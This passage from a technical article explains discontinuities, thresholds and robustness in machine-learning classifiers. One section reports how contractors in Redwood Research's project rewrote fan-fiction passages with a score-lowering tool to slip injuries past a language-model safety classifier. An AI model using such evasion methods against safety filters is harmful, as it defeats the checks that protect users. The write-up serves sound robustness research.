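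### Adding the boundary term back

Sometimes the boundary term is easy to compute. A coin that shows 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has average p, so the correct slope is 1, although each flip has slope 0. *Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (Arya, Schauer and colleagues, 2022) adds a correction to each flip, equal to the size of the jump that a slightly larger p could cause times the rate at which that jump becomes likelier. The correction is 0 for a flip that shows 1 and 1/(1 − p) for a flip that shows 0, which could jump by 1. At p = 0.6, 40% of flips show 0 and each has a correction of 2.5, so the average over all flips is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, the correct slope.

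Arya and colleagues give rules for chaining such corrections through a whole program, and they use them to differentiate random walks and a randomised Game of Life. The method needs jumps that come from random draws with known probabilities. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger (2023) point out in *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* that it does not cover programs that branch on their inputs. It therefore does not apply to a network with hard thresholds, whose branches depend on its input.

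### Replacing the step with a steep curve

One can instead replace each step inside the network with a continuous curve, such as the logistic function of the running example. The slopes are then correct, but for a different network, since a unit that outputs 0.4 during training outputs 0 when the step is put back afterwards. A steeper curve narrows this gap. Because the curve has no jump, the averaged slopes are still correct in theory, but with a realistic number of samples they can be nearly as misleading as with a real jump.

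Consider a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of width 0.001 around zero, and let its input be θ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. At θ = 0, the average output has slope 0.4. A sample lands on the ramp with probability 0.0004, and there the slope is 1,000. About 96% of batches of 100 samples have no sample on the ramp, so they give a slope of exactly 0. The other 4% give 10 or more. The mean over many batches is still 0.4, but no single batch gives a value close to that. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the true slope takes about 250,000 samples.

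Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. Its worst feature is that it can't be detected from a typical batch, because all the slopes in the batch match. The true variance grows in proportion to 1/width as the ramp narrows, but an estimate from one batch will usually be zero.

The logarithm that fixed the problem with the steep score in the previous section doesn't help with hidden units, because it cancels only the flatness of the network's final output. The chain rule still multiplies every gradient that passes through a hidden unit by that unit's slope.

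### The straight-through estimator

Another remedy, the straight-through estimator, keeps the hard step when the network computes its output but changes the slope used to compute the gradient. As the software works backwards through the network, it treats each step as the identity function, which has slope 1. In *Globally Optimal Training of Neural Networks with Threshold Activation Functions*, Ergen, Gulluk and colleagues (2023) trace this method to Hinton in 2012 and Bengio and colleagues in 2013. Later variants use the slope of ReLU or of a clipped ReLU instead.

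A network with one unit shows a benefit and a drawback of using the straight-through slope. Let the output be h = step(w), with target 0.3 and loss (h − 0.3)²/2. The true slope of the loss in w is 0 on both sides of the jump, so ordinary gradient descent never changes w. The straight-through slope is h − 0.3. With step size 0.1, w falls by 0.07 whenever h is 1 and rises by 0.03 whenever h is 0, so training reaches the jump from either side and then keeps crossing it. In the long run h is 1 in three steps out of ten, which matches the target on average, but the loss is lowest at h = 0, which any negative w gives.

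The straight-through slope often points in a useful direction, but it is not the gradient of the loss, and the descent lemma gives no guarantee for it. Arya and colleagues derive the straight-through estimator as a biased special case of their own method. In a small test by Ergen and colleagues, with five data points and 24 hidden units, all five runs with the estimator ended above the lowest possible loss.

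### Adding noise to the parameters

Averaging the loss over random noise added to the weights turns a jump into a smooth rise. Consider a step function that outputs 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. If its input is θ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, its average output is the probability that the input is positive. As a function of θ, this probability is a Gaussian cumulative curve with slope about 0.4/σ at θ = 0. The same averaging smooths any bounded loss.

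In the four-point example, the error rate had slope 0 at b = 1.5. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 on b, the average error rate there has slope 0.24, so gradient descent moves b in the right direction. But with a standard deviation of only 0.05, the nearest training points are ten standard deviations away, so the slope is below 10⁻²⁰.

How one computes the slope matters as well. If the software differentiates each noisy copy of a step and averages, every slope is 0 and so is the average, which is Sornwanee's problem again. The alternative uses only values of the loss f. With z for a standard Gaussian draw, the slope of the smoothed loss is the average of

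f(θ + σz)·z/σ.

Draws that raise the loss push the update away from their direction. For the step at θ = 0, half the draws give 0 and the rest give z/σ, so the average over all draws is the correct 0.4/σ. The formula doesn't use the slope of f, so it still works when f jumps.

Suh and colleagues compared averaged slopes with this value-based estimate on simulated control tasks. In one, a block had to push another block to a goal, with the contact between them modelled as a spring. Averaged slopes did better when the spring was soft (stiffness 10), but the value-based estimate did better when it was stiff (1,000). In a friction task, averaged slopes led at first, but performance soon collapsed because they contain no information about the edge where the object slides off a box. In a tennis-like game with 21 adjustable parameters, the value-based estimate found a policy that returned the ball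 from varied starting positions, while the policy trained on averaged slopes still missed many balls. A mixture of the two estimates, which relies on averaged slopes only while they roughly agree with the value-based ones, also succeeded and was slightly faster.

Suh and colleagues' bound on the variance of the value-based estimate grows with the number of noisy quantities and with 1/σ², so a large network needs many evaluations of the loss, and it needs even more when the noise is smaller. More noise, however, moves the minimum of the smoothed loss away from that of the original.

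One of Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger's methods avoids some of the sampling by running both sides of every branch in a program and weighting the results by the probability that Gaussian noise on the input would lead to each. The number of branch combinations soon becomes unmanageable, so the method merges them, which makes the result approximate. How well it works depends on how complicated the branching is. Their other estimator, which combines sampling with automatic differentiation, was competitive on all four of their test problems.

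### Threshold networks as a convex problem

Ergen and colleagues eliminate the jumps by changing what training searches over. On a fixed set of n training points, a hidden unit with a threshold outputs either 0 or 1 for each point, and its weights matter only through the resulting pattern. For the three points −1, 0 and 1 on a line, one threshold can produce six of the eight patterns of 0s and 1s. It can't separate the middle point from both its neighbours, which rules out 010 and 101.

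If one lists all the achievable patterns as columns of a matrix D, a two-layer threshold network's output on the training points is Dw, where w says how strongly the output layer weights each pattern. Training with the usual penalty on squared weights becomes

minimise |Dw − y|²/2 + β·(sum of the absolute values of w),

where y lists the labels and β sets the strength of the penalty. This is the Lasso, a standard convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one. A solution with at most n + 1 nonzero weights always exists, so the hidden layer needs at most that many units. The same reformulation works for other convex losses, cross-entropy among them, and for deeper networks.

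Its weakness is the size of D. If the n training points have rank r (roughly, the number of independent input dimensions), solving the problem takes time on the order of n³ʳ. For 1,000 points of rank 5, that is about 10⁴⁵ steps. For very wide networks that can produce every pattern, the problem can be solved much faster, in time proportional to n. In tests on real data, Ergen and colleagues solved the Lasso for only a random subset of patterns, which no longer guarantees the global optimum.

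They compared the convex method with the straight-through estimator and three of its variants on 13 two-class datasets, using two-layer networks. The convex method had or tied for the highest test accuracy on nine datasets and was fastest on eleven. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, it reached 81.6% in 9 seconds, against 81.0% in 84 seconds for the plain straight-through estimator. Most of the accuracy gaps are about this small and comparable to the variation between runs. The convex method's clearest gain was on tic-tac-toe positions (98.0% against 95.4%). On the Titanic passenger data, the best straight-through variant was more accurate, with 79.6% against the convex method's 77.8%.

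On synthetic data with no more points than input dimensions, such as 50 points in 50 dimensions, the convex two-layer method reached a lower training loss than the straight-through variants but was less accurate on the test data.

### Training without gradients

The value-based estimate above does not use the gradient of the original loss. *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (Le, 2026) replaces the estimate's random noise with a more regular search, called PolyStep. PolyStep divides the parameters into small blocks, typically of eight numbers. For each block, it evaluates the loss at the corners of a randomly rotated simplex (a triangle in two dimensions, a shape with nine corners in eight) around the current values. It weights the direction to each corner in proportion to exp(−loss/ε), where ε is a temperature setting, and moves the block along the weighted average.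 If all the corners have the same loss, the directions cancel and the block does not move.

The "optimal transport" in the title refers to interpreting these weights as the optimal way to send mass from blocks to directions, with a bonus for spreading it out. In the main experiments, the weights reduce to an ordinary softmax. Le did not establish a benefit from a fuller transport calculation, or from using softmax weights instead of simpler ones.

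The probes in each pair have to be far enough apart for a jump to fall between them. For a classifier with weights rounded to 8-bit integers, the two losses were identical in 99.5% of pairs spaced 10⁻⁵ apart, but in 0.04% of pairs spaced 10⁻³ apart.

Le's main experiment trains a spiking network to classify the handwritten digits of MNIST. Each spiking neuron accumulates input over 15 time steps, emits a 1 when its total reaches a threshold, and resets. PolyStep reached 93.0% test accuracy. OpenAI-ES, which adds Gaussian noise to the weights as described above, reached 79.6% with the same number of loss evaluations. PolyStep was ahead with all five random seeds, but the significance test Le used cannot reach the customary 5% level with only five seeds.

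Le also trained a small classifier, with 1,538 parameters, on top of the language model GPT-2 to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. GPT-2's weights stayed fixed. In this comparison, MeZO estimates a slope from two evaluations, and Adam uses ordinary gradients.

| Method | 8-bit weights | Weights reduced to their sign | Unrounded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 49.8% | 50.1% | 81.6% |
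| MeZO | 67.3% | 52.0% | 62.6% |
| PolyStep | 67.1% | 72.7% | 51.2% |

Rounding sets Adam's gradient to zero (apart from two parameters in the sign-only version), and Adam then does no better than guessing. Without rounding, Adam does far better than PolyStep, which is close to guessing. One reason is that PolyStep needs about 2,300 evaluations per update here, so its budget of 500,000 allowed only about 217 updates. The computation per update grows with the number of parameters searched, and a network of 4.2 million parameters that Le trained from scratch stayed near chance.

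The advantage also disappeared on other hard networks when budgets were equal. OpenAI-ES scored slightly higher on a network whose attention picks a single item (86.95% against 86.41%), and the two methods were level on a mixture of experts. More importantly, none of Le's comparisons includes the straight-through estimator with the hard steps in place. The gradient-based reference for the spiking network used smooth spikes throughout and reached 86.3%, with large variation between seeds. The results therefore show that these networks can be trained without gradients, but not that doing so works better than using the usual approximate gradients.

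Le proves a convergence bound for an idealised version of the method. When he moved the spiking network's settings closer to those in his theory, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 54.7%. In a one-seed test of the individual changes, letting the steps shrink over time was by far the most damaging. Davis and colleagues' theorem for kinks has a condition much like this one.

### When do jumps do little harm?

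Le measured how much the loss changes when a network crosses one of its jumps.

| Network | What changes at the jump | Crossings that leave the loss unchanged | Median change in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking | A neuron fires or doesn't | 69% | 0.0000004 |
| Staircase activations | An activation moves up a step | 0% | 0.000003 |
| Hard attention | A different item wins | 0% | 0.000015 |
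| 8-bit weights | A weight rounds differently | 11% | 0.000016 |
| Mixture of experts | A different expert runs | 0% | 0.0012 |

The spiking network is the hardest to train with ordinary gradients. Jumps do little harm when most of the change in the loss comes from slopes, but this network's loss depends on the weights only through spike counts, so its slope is 0 almost everywhere and all of the change happens in jumps. Making each jump smaller doesn't necessarily help, because the boundary term depends on the number of jumps as well as their height. For example, if a dataset becomes a hundred times larger, each jump in the error rate becomes a hundred times smaller, but there are a hundred times as many, so gradient descent on the error rate works no better.

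A gradient penalty can make the loss jump. In *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) trained image classifiers with a loss term that penalises the slope of the network's output with respect to its input. In a ReLU network, this term is discontinuous in the parameters. A single unit v·max(0, wx + b) has input slope vw when it is active and 0 when it isn't, so the squared slope jumps between 0 and (vw)² as b passes −wx. The biases receive no gradient from the penalty. Nevertheless, Varga and colleagues saw no optimisation trouble that they could attribute to the discontinuity, and the penalty improved accuracy, especially with few training examples.

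They speculate that such losses are "close to continuous". A simpler explanation may be enough. The cross-entropy part of the loss is still continuous and gives every weight, including the biases, a gradient, so the missing boundary term affects only an added penalty. However, they make their observation only in passing and did not compare the penalty with a continuous version, which they would need to do to measure the harm from the discontinuity.

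### Jumps in mixture-of-experts routing

Le's measurements suggest that the jumps from top-k routing can be comparatively large. A common design multiplies each active expert's output by its gate weight. The loss then has a slope in that weight, so gradient descent can adjust the gate as well as the active experts. But the slopes leave out the effect of switching to a different expert. That effect is the difference in loss between the two experts, multiplied by the density of inputs at the tie between them. It is small if the tied experts give similar outputs, and may be large if they have specialised.

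Two-way ties between experts contribute to the slope of the average loss even though they are rare. In Tran Huu and colleagues' bound, the share of inputs within ε of such a tie shrinks in proportion to ε. A change of size ε in the gate's weights can therefore send a share of inputs proportional to ε to another expert, and each of those inputs changes the loss by a finite amount. Dividing the total change by ε leaves a finite slope, as in Sornwanee's example. The share of inputs near a three-way tie shrinks like ε², so their contribution to the slope disappears as ε approaches zero.

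People train large language models with top-k routing by gradient descent, so the jumps clearly don't prevent training. Le's experiment doesn't show whether they make training less stable or the result worse. His network had four experts and sorted small images of digits and clothing into 20 classes. PolyStep reached 90.49% and OpenAI-ES 90.52% with equal budgets, but neither method uses slopes, and he reports no gradient-trained version. He also notes that large sparse models use different routing and training recipes. A clean test would train the same model with top-k routing and with a continuous gate such as ReMoE's, then compare how often the loss spikes and what its final value is.

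### Does dropout make the loss discontinuous?

Dropout does not make the loss discontinuous in the weights, contrary to Kumar's reason for leaving it out. At every training step, dropout draws a random mask that sets some units to zero and usually scales up the rest. A fixed mask only multiplies some numbers in the network by constants, so the loss is as continuous in the weights as it was without dropout. Drawing a new mask at the next step changes the loss abruptly even if the weights don't change, as does drawing a new batch of examples.

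The loss averaged over masks is continuous too, because there are finitely many masks and their probabilities don't depend on the network's weights, which makes the average a fixed weighted sum of continuous functions. Wherever the individual slopes exist, the slope of the average is the same weighted sum of those slopes. For example, if the loss is (mw − 1)² and the mask value m is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the slopes at w = 1 are 0 and 4, with mean 2. The average loss is (1 + (2w − 1)²)/2, and its slope at w = 1 is also 2, so there is no boundary term.

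That changes if training also adjusts the dropout rate. A unit stays on when a uniform random number falls below an adjustable probability p. For a fixed random number, the unit switches on abruptly as p rises, so averaging the slopes with respect to p omits the boundary term, as in Arya and colleagues' coin example.

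## What does a threshold do to a continuous score?

A threshold makes the decision jump even when the score is continuous. Any other rule that uses both labels also has to jump somewhere if inputs can change gradually from one class into the other.

### Why every rule with two labels jumps

Suppose a decision rule labels input a "no" and input b "yes", and a path of allowed inputs joins a to b. We can find a jump on that path with the following steps.

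1. Travel along the path from a to b in one minute, and check the label of the input halfway through. Whichever label it has, one of the two half-minutes starts with one label and ends with the other. Keep that half-minute.
2. Halve it again in the same way, and continue. The time intervals shrink towards a single moment, and the inputs at their two ends close in on the input c reached at that moment.
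3. The input c has one of the two labels. Every interval has an end with the other label, and these ends come as close to c as one likes.
4. With the labels coded as 0 and 1, no δ therefore satisfies the definition of continuity at c when ε is one half.

Here, a set is connected if such a path joins every pair of its points. A continuous function with only two possible values must be constant on a connected set. So any classifier that uses both labels there has a decision boundary, which is the set of inputs that have inputs with both labels arbitrarily close to them. Every path from a "yes" input to a "no" input meets this boundary.

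The toy spam filter from the first section labels (1, 2) as spam and (1, 1) as not spam. Suppose we repeatedly halve the segment between them, each time keeping the half whose ends have different labels. The first three midpoints, at x₂ = 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, are "not spam", and the fourth, at 1.9375, is "spam". After 20 halvings, we have two emails less than a millionth apart, on either side of x₂ = 1.9, with different labels. Anyone who can submit emails and see the labels can run this search without knowing the weights or the score.

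The proof also covers classifiers whose score jumps, because it doesn't use the score. A continuous score must equal the threshold t somewhere on the path, but one that jumps, as can happen with top-k routing, may cross t without equalling it.

### When are the inputs connected?

The statement by Brau and colleagues that only a constant classifier can be Lipschitz requires a connected set of inputs. Suppose the inputs lie in two separate intervals, from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, and a classifier answers "no" (0) on the left and "yes" (1) on the right. This classifier is continuous, and even Lipschitz with constant 1/2, because the answers differ by 1 and the intervals are 2 apart. The set of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1 is connected, because one can fade any image gradually into any other, but the set of images that people actually take may not be.

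A finite training set is never connected (unless it has only one point), and every rule is continuous on it. Whether a whole population is connected depends on the problem. Incomes and blood pressures fill their ranges without large gaps, and some handwritten digits lie between a 4 and a 9. There may be no chain of natural photographs leading from cats to lorries, but the network also accepts images that fade from one to the other, and an attacker can submit them. A boundary that lies in a gap in the natural data is harmless there, but the gap doesn't remove the boundary, and training may not put it there.

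### Buridan's Principle

In a puzzle named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, a donkey stands exactly between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 2012) turns the puzzle into a claim about every physical mechanism that has to choose between two options.

The bales are at positions 0 and 1, and A(x, T) is the donkey's position at time T if it starts at x. A donkey that reaches a bale stays there, so A(0, T) = 0 and A(1, T) = 1. Lamport assumes that physical systems are continuous, so for any fixed T, A(x, T) is a continuous function of x. As x goes from 0 to 1, A(x, T) must then take every value between 0 and 1, so some range of starting points leaves the donkey between the bales at time T, however large T is. Lamport concludes that no mechanism can make a discrete decision about a continuous input within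 a bounded time.

Most decisions can still be quick. Suppose the donkey always walks away from the midpoint at a speed equal to its distance from it. If it starts 0.05 from the midpoint, it reaches a bale in 2.3 units of time, and each tenfold reduction in the starting distance adds another 2.3. A donkey that starts exactly at the midpoint never moves. When all starting positions are equally likely, the probability that the donkey is still undecided at time T is exp(−T), which is less than 0.005% at T = 10 but never zero.

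Lamport considers and rejects the idea that random noise avoids the problem. Random vibrations make it impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge on purpose, but if the ball starts in a random position, they are as likely to keep it balanced as to knock it off. No experiment can show that a delay has no upper limit, so he treats the principle as a practical warning that a decision may occasionally take far longer than usual. A specially designed test can make a circuit that normally decides within a microsecond hang for milliseconds.

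A computer that compares a stored score with 0.5 always returns an answer in a fixed time. Lamport's argument does not apply here because the possible inputs are disconnected. Each bit in the computer's memory is a voltage in one of two separate ranges, and the computer doesn't read the bit while it is changing.

It does apply where a computer first turns a physical quantity into bits, as with video input, or checks a signal that can arrive at any moment. If 0 volts means 0 and 5 volts means 1, a circuit that has not settled may output 2.5 volts, which some parts of the machine read as 0 and others as 1. Engineers give the circuit more time, because in a good design the probability that it has not settled falls exponentially with time.

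Lamport's donkey may take any length of time to choose between two bales of hay, because its position varies continuously with its starting point. A digital threshold decides within a fixed time, but its output jumps at the cutoff. A classifier running on stored numbers therefore doesn't get stuck undecided, and any harm comes from the jump.

### Moving the threshold

Changing t moves the boundary. In the running example, s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−kx)) equals t at

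x = log(t/(1 − t))/k.

| Threshold t | Boundary for k = 1 | Boundary for k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0018 | −6.318 | −0.0063 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.197 | 0.0022 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 0.0046 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the boundary by 2.197/k, which is about 2.2 for the gentle curve and 0.0022 for the steep one. Each classifier's sensitivity to the choice of threshold also depends on where the inputs are, so the steep one is not necessarily less sensitive.

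The decision changes for exactly those inputs that score at least 0.5 but less than 0.9. With k = 1,000 and inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, that is 0.11% of them. With the same k, if half of all inputs lie between 0 and 0.002, half of all decisions change. If k = 1 but every input is at −5 or 5, no decisions change, because those inputs score 0.007 and 0.993. The value of k also depends on the units. Measuring x in thousandths turns k = 1,000 into k = 1 without changing any decision. How much a threshold matters therefore depends on how many inputs score near it, and a histogram of the scores is enough to show this.

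### Choosing a threshold after training

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, does not contain the threshold t. People often choose t after training, when they know how bad each kind of mistake is. If the score p is the true probability that a text is harmful, and letting a harmful text through is C times as bad as blocking a harmless one, blocking is the better choice when p·C is at least 1 − p, so the threshold should be 1/(1 + C). For C = 555, that is about 0.0018.

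This works without retraining if the scores are accurate near the new threshold. A low training loss is weak evidence that they are. With t = 0.0018, a harmful text that gets through has a cross-entropy above −log(0.0018), or about 6.3, so if the mean loss is 0.01, such misses can make up at most 0.16% of the examples. But a harmless text that scores just above 0.0018 has a loss of only about 0.0018, so a classifier with the same mean loss could block every harmless text.

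*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that used thresholds of this size, built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model continued short passages of fan fiction by one sentence, and a classifier with 304 million parameters scored each continuation for whether it introduced an injury to a character. The system discarded any sentence that scored above the threshold and tried another. The researchers wanted the filter to let almost no injuries through, so they looked for the lowest threshold that did not noticeably harm the writing.

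To measure the harm to quality, they asked people to compare filtered and unfiltered continuations. If people preferred the filtered text 50% of the time, the filter had done no harm. They chose the lowest threshold at which they could be confident that this rate would stay above 48%. For the four versions of the classifier, the thresholds were between 0.0017 and 0.0021. In a direct comparison on 5,000 prompts, people preferred the filtered text 49.2% to 49.6% of the time. The classifiers missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious passages in a test set of about 100,000.

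The loss of quality was small, but the filter threw away a lot of harmless text. The final version blocked 24.5% of the harmless passages in the test set, nearly ten for each injurious one it caught. In use, the filters rejected 50–60% of proposed sentences, so the system had to write two or more for each one it kept. This was acceptable because a replacement sentence was nearly as good. A bank that turned away a quarter of its good applicants could not replace them so easily, so the result doesn't carry over to decisions about particular people or documents.

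Ziegler and colleagues also noticed the mismatch between the loss and the threshold. Cross-entropy loss falls by the same amount when an injurious passage's score rises from 1% to 2% as when it rises from 50% to 100%, because the score doubles in both cases. With a threshold of 2%, only the first change matters. They tried mean squared error and several losses they had designed to account for this, and the resulting classifiers behaved similarly. They did not study this rigorously, so the result is only weak evidence that the choice of loss is unimportant.

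Later that year, Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), gave a more critical account of the project in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. Contractors had rewritten passages to get past the classifier, using a tool that suggested words to lower the score. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier passed more than 99% of a validation set of these passages, although people had labelled most of them injurious. The paper had reported very few misses on this kind of data at the strict threshold, so nearly all the injurious rewrites must have scored between about 0.002 and 0.5, where the strict threshold rejects them and the looser one passes them.

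The strict threshold did not stop determined attackers. Contractors using the tool needed 26 minutes on average to get an injury past the final classifier, compared with 13 minutes for the version without adversarial training (training on examples designed to fool the classifier). In about 40 minutes, a colleague of Ziegler's produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. It scored 0.10%, below even the strict threshold. A threshold of 0.09% would have caught it but also blocked more harmless text, and the next attacker would still have had a boundary to look for. Ziegler called the results weaker than the team had hoped and regretted the positive tone of their first announcement.

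### Refusing to decide near the threshold

A classifier can also abstain when the score is close to t. It outputs "yes" if the score is at least t + h, "no" if it is at most t − h, and otherwise passes the case to a person or requests more information. If the score has Lipschitz constant L, then an input that gets "yes" and one that gets "no" are at least 2h/L apart, because their scores differ by at least 2h and the score can't change by more than L times the distance between the inputs.

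In the running example with k = 4, L is 1, so the guaranteed separation is 0.2 when t = 0.5 and h = 0.1. The classifier answers "yes" when x is at least 0.101 and "no" when x is at most −0.101, so the actual separation is 0.203. With k = 1,000, the guaranteed separation for the same band is only 0.0008. If the score can jump, there may be no separation, because two inputs on either side of a jump can score 0.3 and 0.7 however close together they are.

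The band replaces the one boundary at t with two, at t − h and t + h. An input that scores just above 0.6 gets "yes", while a nearly identical one gets no answer. The connectedness proof works just as well with three labels, so adding "no answer" as a third label can't remove the jump. Lamport points out that a driver who plans to stop at a railway crossing whenever he can't tell whether there is time to cross still has to decide whether he can tell.

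Abstention is useful when an abrupt change from "yes" to "no answer" does less harm than one from "yes" to "no". A hospital that sends borderline scans to a second doctor gains something, because a tiny difference between two scans can no longer turn a clean bill of health directly into a diagnosis. The cost is the share of scans that score within the band, so here too it matters how many inputs lie near t. If the system must act anyway, the benefit disappears. The people who labelled Redwood's training data could answer "Unsure", but the researchers trained the classifier on only two labels and counted these passages as injurious. The third answer just moved the boundary. (Abstention can also play a part in training, which a later section covers.)

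Some cases don't require a discrete decision. Lamport's example is someone who can't choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream and takes half of each. An email program could sort messages by their spam score instead of hiding some of them, and a lender could increase the size of a loan gradually with the score. The output is then as continuous as the score. A university can't do this when it must either admit an applicant or not.

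### Deciding at random

Even when the outcome must be yes or no, its probability can vary continuously. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) uses this to define fairness as treating similar people similarly. A distance d(x, y) between 0 and 1 measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand. The classifier assigns each person a probability for each outcome, then draws the outcome at random using those probabilities. It is fair if the probabilities for any two people differ by at most d(x, y). The difference is measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between the outcome probabilities, which for two outcomes is the absolute difference in the probability of "yes".

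This is a Lipschitz condition with constant 1, applied to probabilities instead of decisions. A classifier that gives everybody the same chance always satisfies it, so the aim is to find the most useful classifier that does. Dwork and colleagues show that this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Obtaining and justifying a good distance is much harder. They call it one of the most challenging parts of their approach, and they expect the distance used in practice to be society's best current approximation.

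The guarantee also holds under any further processing of the outcome after the classifier draws it, but not under a threshold on the probabilities. Two applicants with a 50.5% and a 49.5% chance of admission get almost the same treatment, but a rule that admits everyone with at least a 50% chance always accepts the first and rejects the second.

If a classifier answers "yes" with probability s(x), how it makes the random draw also matters. With a separate draw for each person, two identical applicants with a score of 0.5 get different answers half the time. The classifier could instead draw one threshold r uniformly between 0 and 1 and answer "yes" to everyone whose score is at least r. Two people then get different answers only if r falls between their scores, which happens 1% of the time for scores of 0.505 and 0.495.

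Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, prove that a single random threshold preserves this kind of fairness perfectly, but everyone's result then depends on the same draw. If all applicants score 0.5, the university admits either all of them or none, whereas with separate draws it would admit about half. They also analyse an earlier method that in effect gives different inputs unrelated thresholds. This keeps the overall numbers steady, but it can treat every pair of similar people almost as unfairly as coin flips would. Their own compromise uses hash functions that tend to give nearby inputs the same value, which keeps the totals close to their intended values and weakens the fairness guarantee only slightly.

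People can also change their behaviour in response to a threshold. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) studies applicants who can raise their scores through effort. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a credit score of at least 700, and applicants find it worthwhile to raise their scores by up to 30 points. Someone at 670 makes the effort and gets the loan, while someone at 669 doesn't try and is turned down. The jump has moved from 700 to 670, and it now occurs in applicants' effort as well as in the bank's decision.

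Zuo and Khalili show that the expected decision becomes Lipschitz if the bank draws its threshold from a distribution with a bounded density. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 700 to 800, one extra point of credit score changes the chance of a loan by at most one percentage point. A similar condition limits how much the expected cost of applying can differ between similar people. With a wider spread of thresholds, the bank more often uses one that is worse than the best, so Zuo and Khalili use a linear program to find the most accurate distribution within the density limit.

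Once the bank has drawn a threshold, its decisions are as abrupt as before. Two applicants on either side of the threshold get different decisions however close their scores are, and averaging over other possible draws doesn't change that. Even the average has small jumps if the number of possible thresholds is finite, as it is on a computer. Suppose a classifier chooses with equal probability among N fixed rules, at least one of which uses both labels. Wu and colleagues prove that, on a convex set of inputs, some arbitrarily close pairs then get different answers with probability at least 1/N. With 1,000 possible thresholds, this lower bound is 0.1%, which is small enough to ignore for most purposes.

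Separate draws create another problem if people can try again. Wu and colleagues note that a randomised classifier that is right 99% of the time on every input will probably make a mistake within a few hundred attempts. If an email has a 1% chance of getting through each time, a spammer who sends it unchanged 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one copy through.

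## Does continuity mean that small input changes leave the decision unchanged?

If the score is continuous and not exactly at the threshold, small enough changes to the input leave the decision unchanged. But continuity alone doesn't determine how large those changes can be, and in a trained network the limit can be far below what a person could see.

### What continuity guarantees

Suppose the score s is continuous and s(x) is above the threshold t, so the margin m = s(x) − t is positive.

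1. Choose m/2 as the output tolerance.
2. Continuity at x gives some δ > 0 such that s(x′) is within m/2 of s(x) whenever x′ is within δ of x.
3. All of these scores are at least t + m/2, which is above t.
4. Every input within δ of x therefore gets the same decision as x.

The same steps work for a score below t. With several classes, the top class's lead over each other class is a continuous function, so each lead stays positive within some distance of x. Within the smallest of these distances, all the leads stay positive and the decision is unchanged.

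A classifier with a continuous score can therefore change its decision only at inputs where the score equals t. Continuity doesn't determine whether the decision changes at such an input. The toy spam filter's decision changes at (1, 1.9), where its score is exactly 0.5. The score 0.5 + x² also equals 0.5 at x = 0, but the decision is "yes" on both sides of that point.

### One radius for each input, or one for all?

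By the argument above, every input off the threshold has a safe radius, which may depend on the input. People who want a robust classifier usually want a single radius that is safe for every input. No classifier that uses both labels on a connected set has such a radius, because inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. In the running example, the safe radius at x is |x|, which shrinks to zero as x approaches 0.

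Continuity doesn't guarantee a useful radius even for most inputs. In the running example, an input that scores 0.9 has a margin of 0.4 for any steepness k, but its distance from the boundary is 2.197/k. Raising k makes that distance as small as we like, and the score remains continuous.

Brau and colleagues first define robustness informally: a model is robust at an input if every sufficiently small perturbation leaves its decision unchanged. If we take this literally, any classifier with a continuous score is robust wherever its margin isn't zero, even if an invisible change can fool it. Their formal definition instead fixes a distance ε first and requires the same decision at every input within ε.

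If all pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a continuous score is uniformly continuous, so there is a single δ such that no change smaller than δ alters the decision on any image with a margin of at least m. But the theorem only shows that δ exists, not how large it is. In the running example, where δ = 4ε/k, a margin of 0.4 gives a δ of 0.0016 for k = 1,000 and 0.0000016 for k = 1,000,000. Images with margins below m need an even smaller δ, and no positive δ covers them all. Calculating δ requires a limit on the score's steepness, and the next section obtains a radius by dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant.

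### Many tiny changes can add up

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. A linear score could multiply each number by either 0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. Such a score has no kinks or sudden rises, and its Lipschitz constant is only about 3.9 (0.01 × √150,528).

Image files usually store each value in steps of 1/255, and a change of one step is too small to notice. Suppose an attacker raises every value with a positive weight by one step and lowers every value with a negative weight by one step (ignoring values already at 0 or 1). Each change raises the score by only about 0.00004, but all 150,528 changes together raise it by about 5.9.

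If we instead choose the direction of each change by coin flip, most of the effects cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of 0.01/255 × √150,528, or about 0.015. The attacker's change also alters every value by exactly one step, but it moves the score 388 times as far. This ratio is the square root of the number of values, so it grows with the size of the image.

Suppose an image has a margin of 1. The attacker can change the decision by altering each value by about a sixth of a step. If each value instead changes by one full step with a random sign, the combined effect would have to fall 66 standard deviations from its mean to change the decision, which has a probability below 10⁻⁹⁰⁰. For random signs to succeed once in 44 attempts, each value would have to change by about 33 steps, which anyone would notice. Someone who tested this image a million times with invisible random noise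 would therefore conclude that the decision was perfectly stable.

### Why noise misses a nearby boundary

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove a general version of this result. An input with n values lies at distance ε from a flat boundary, and a tester adds noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ, where δ is at least ε. The probability that the noise crosses the boundary is at most

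½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

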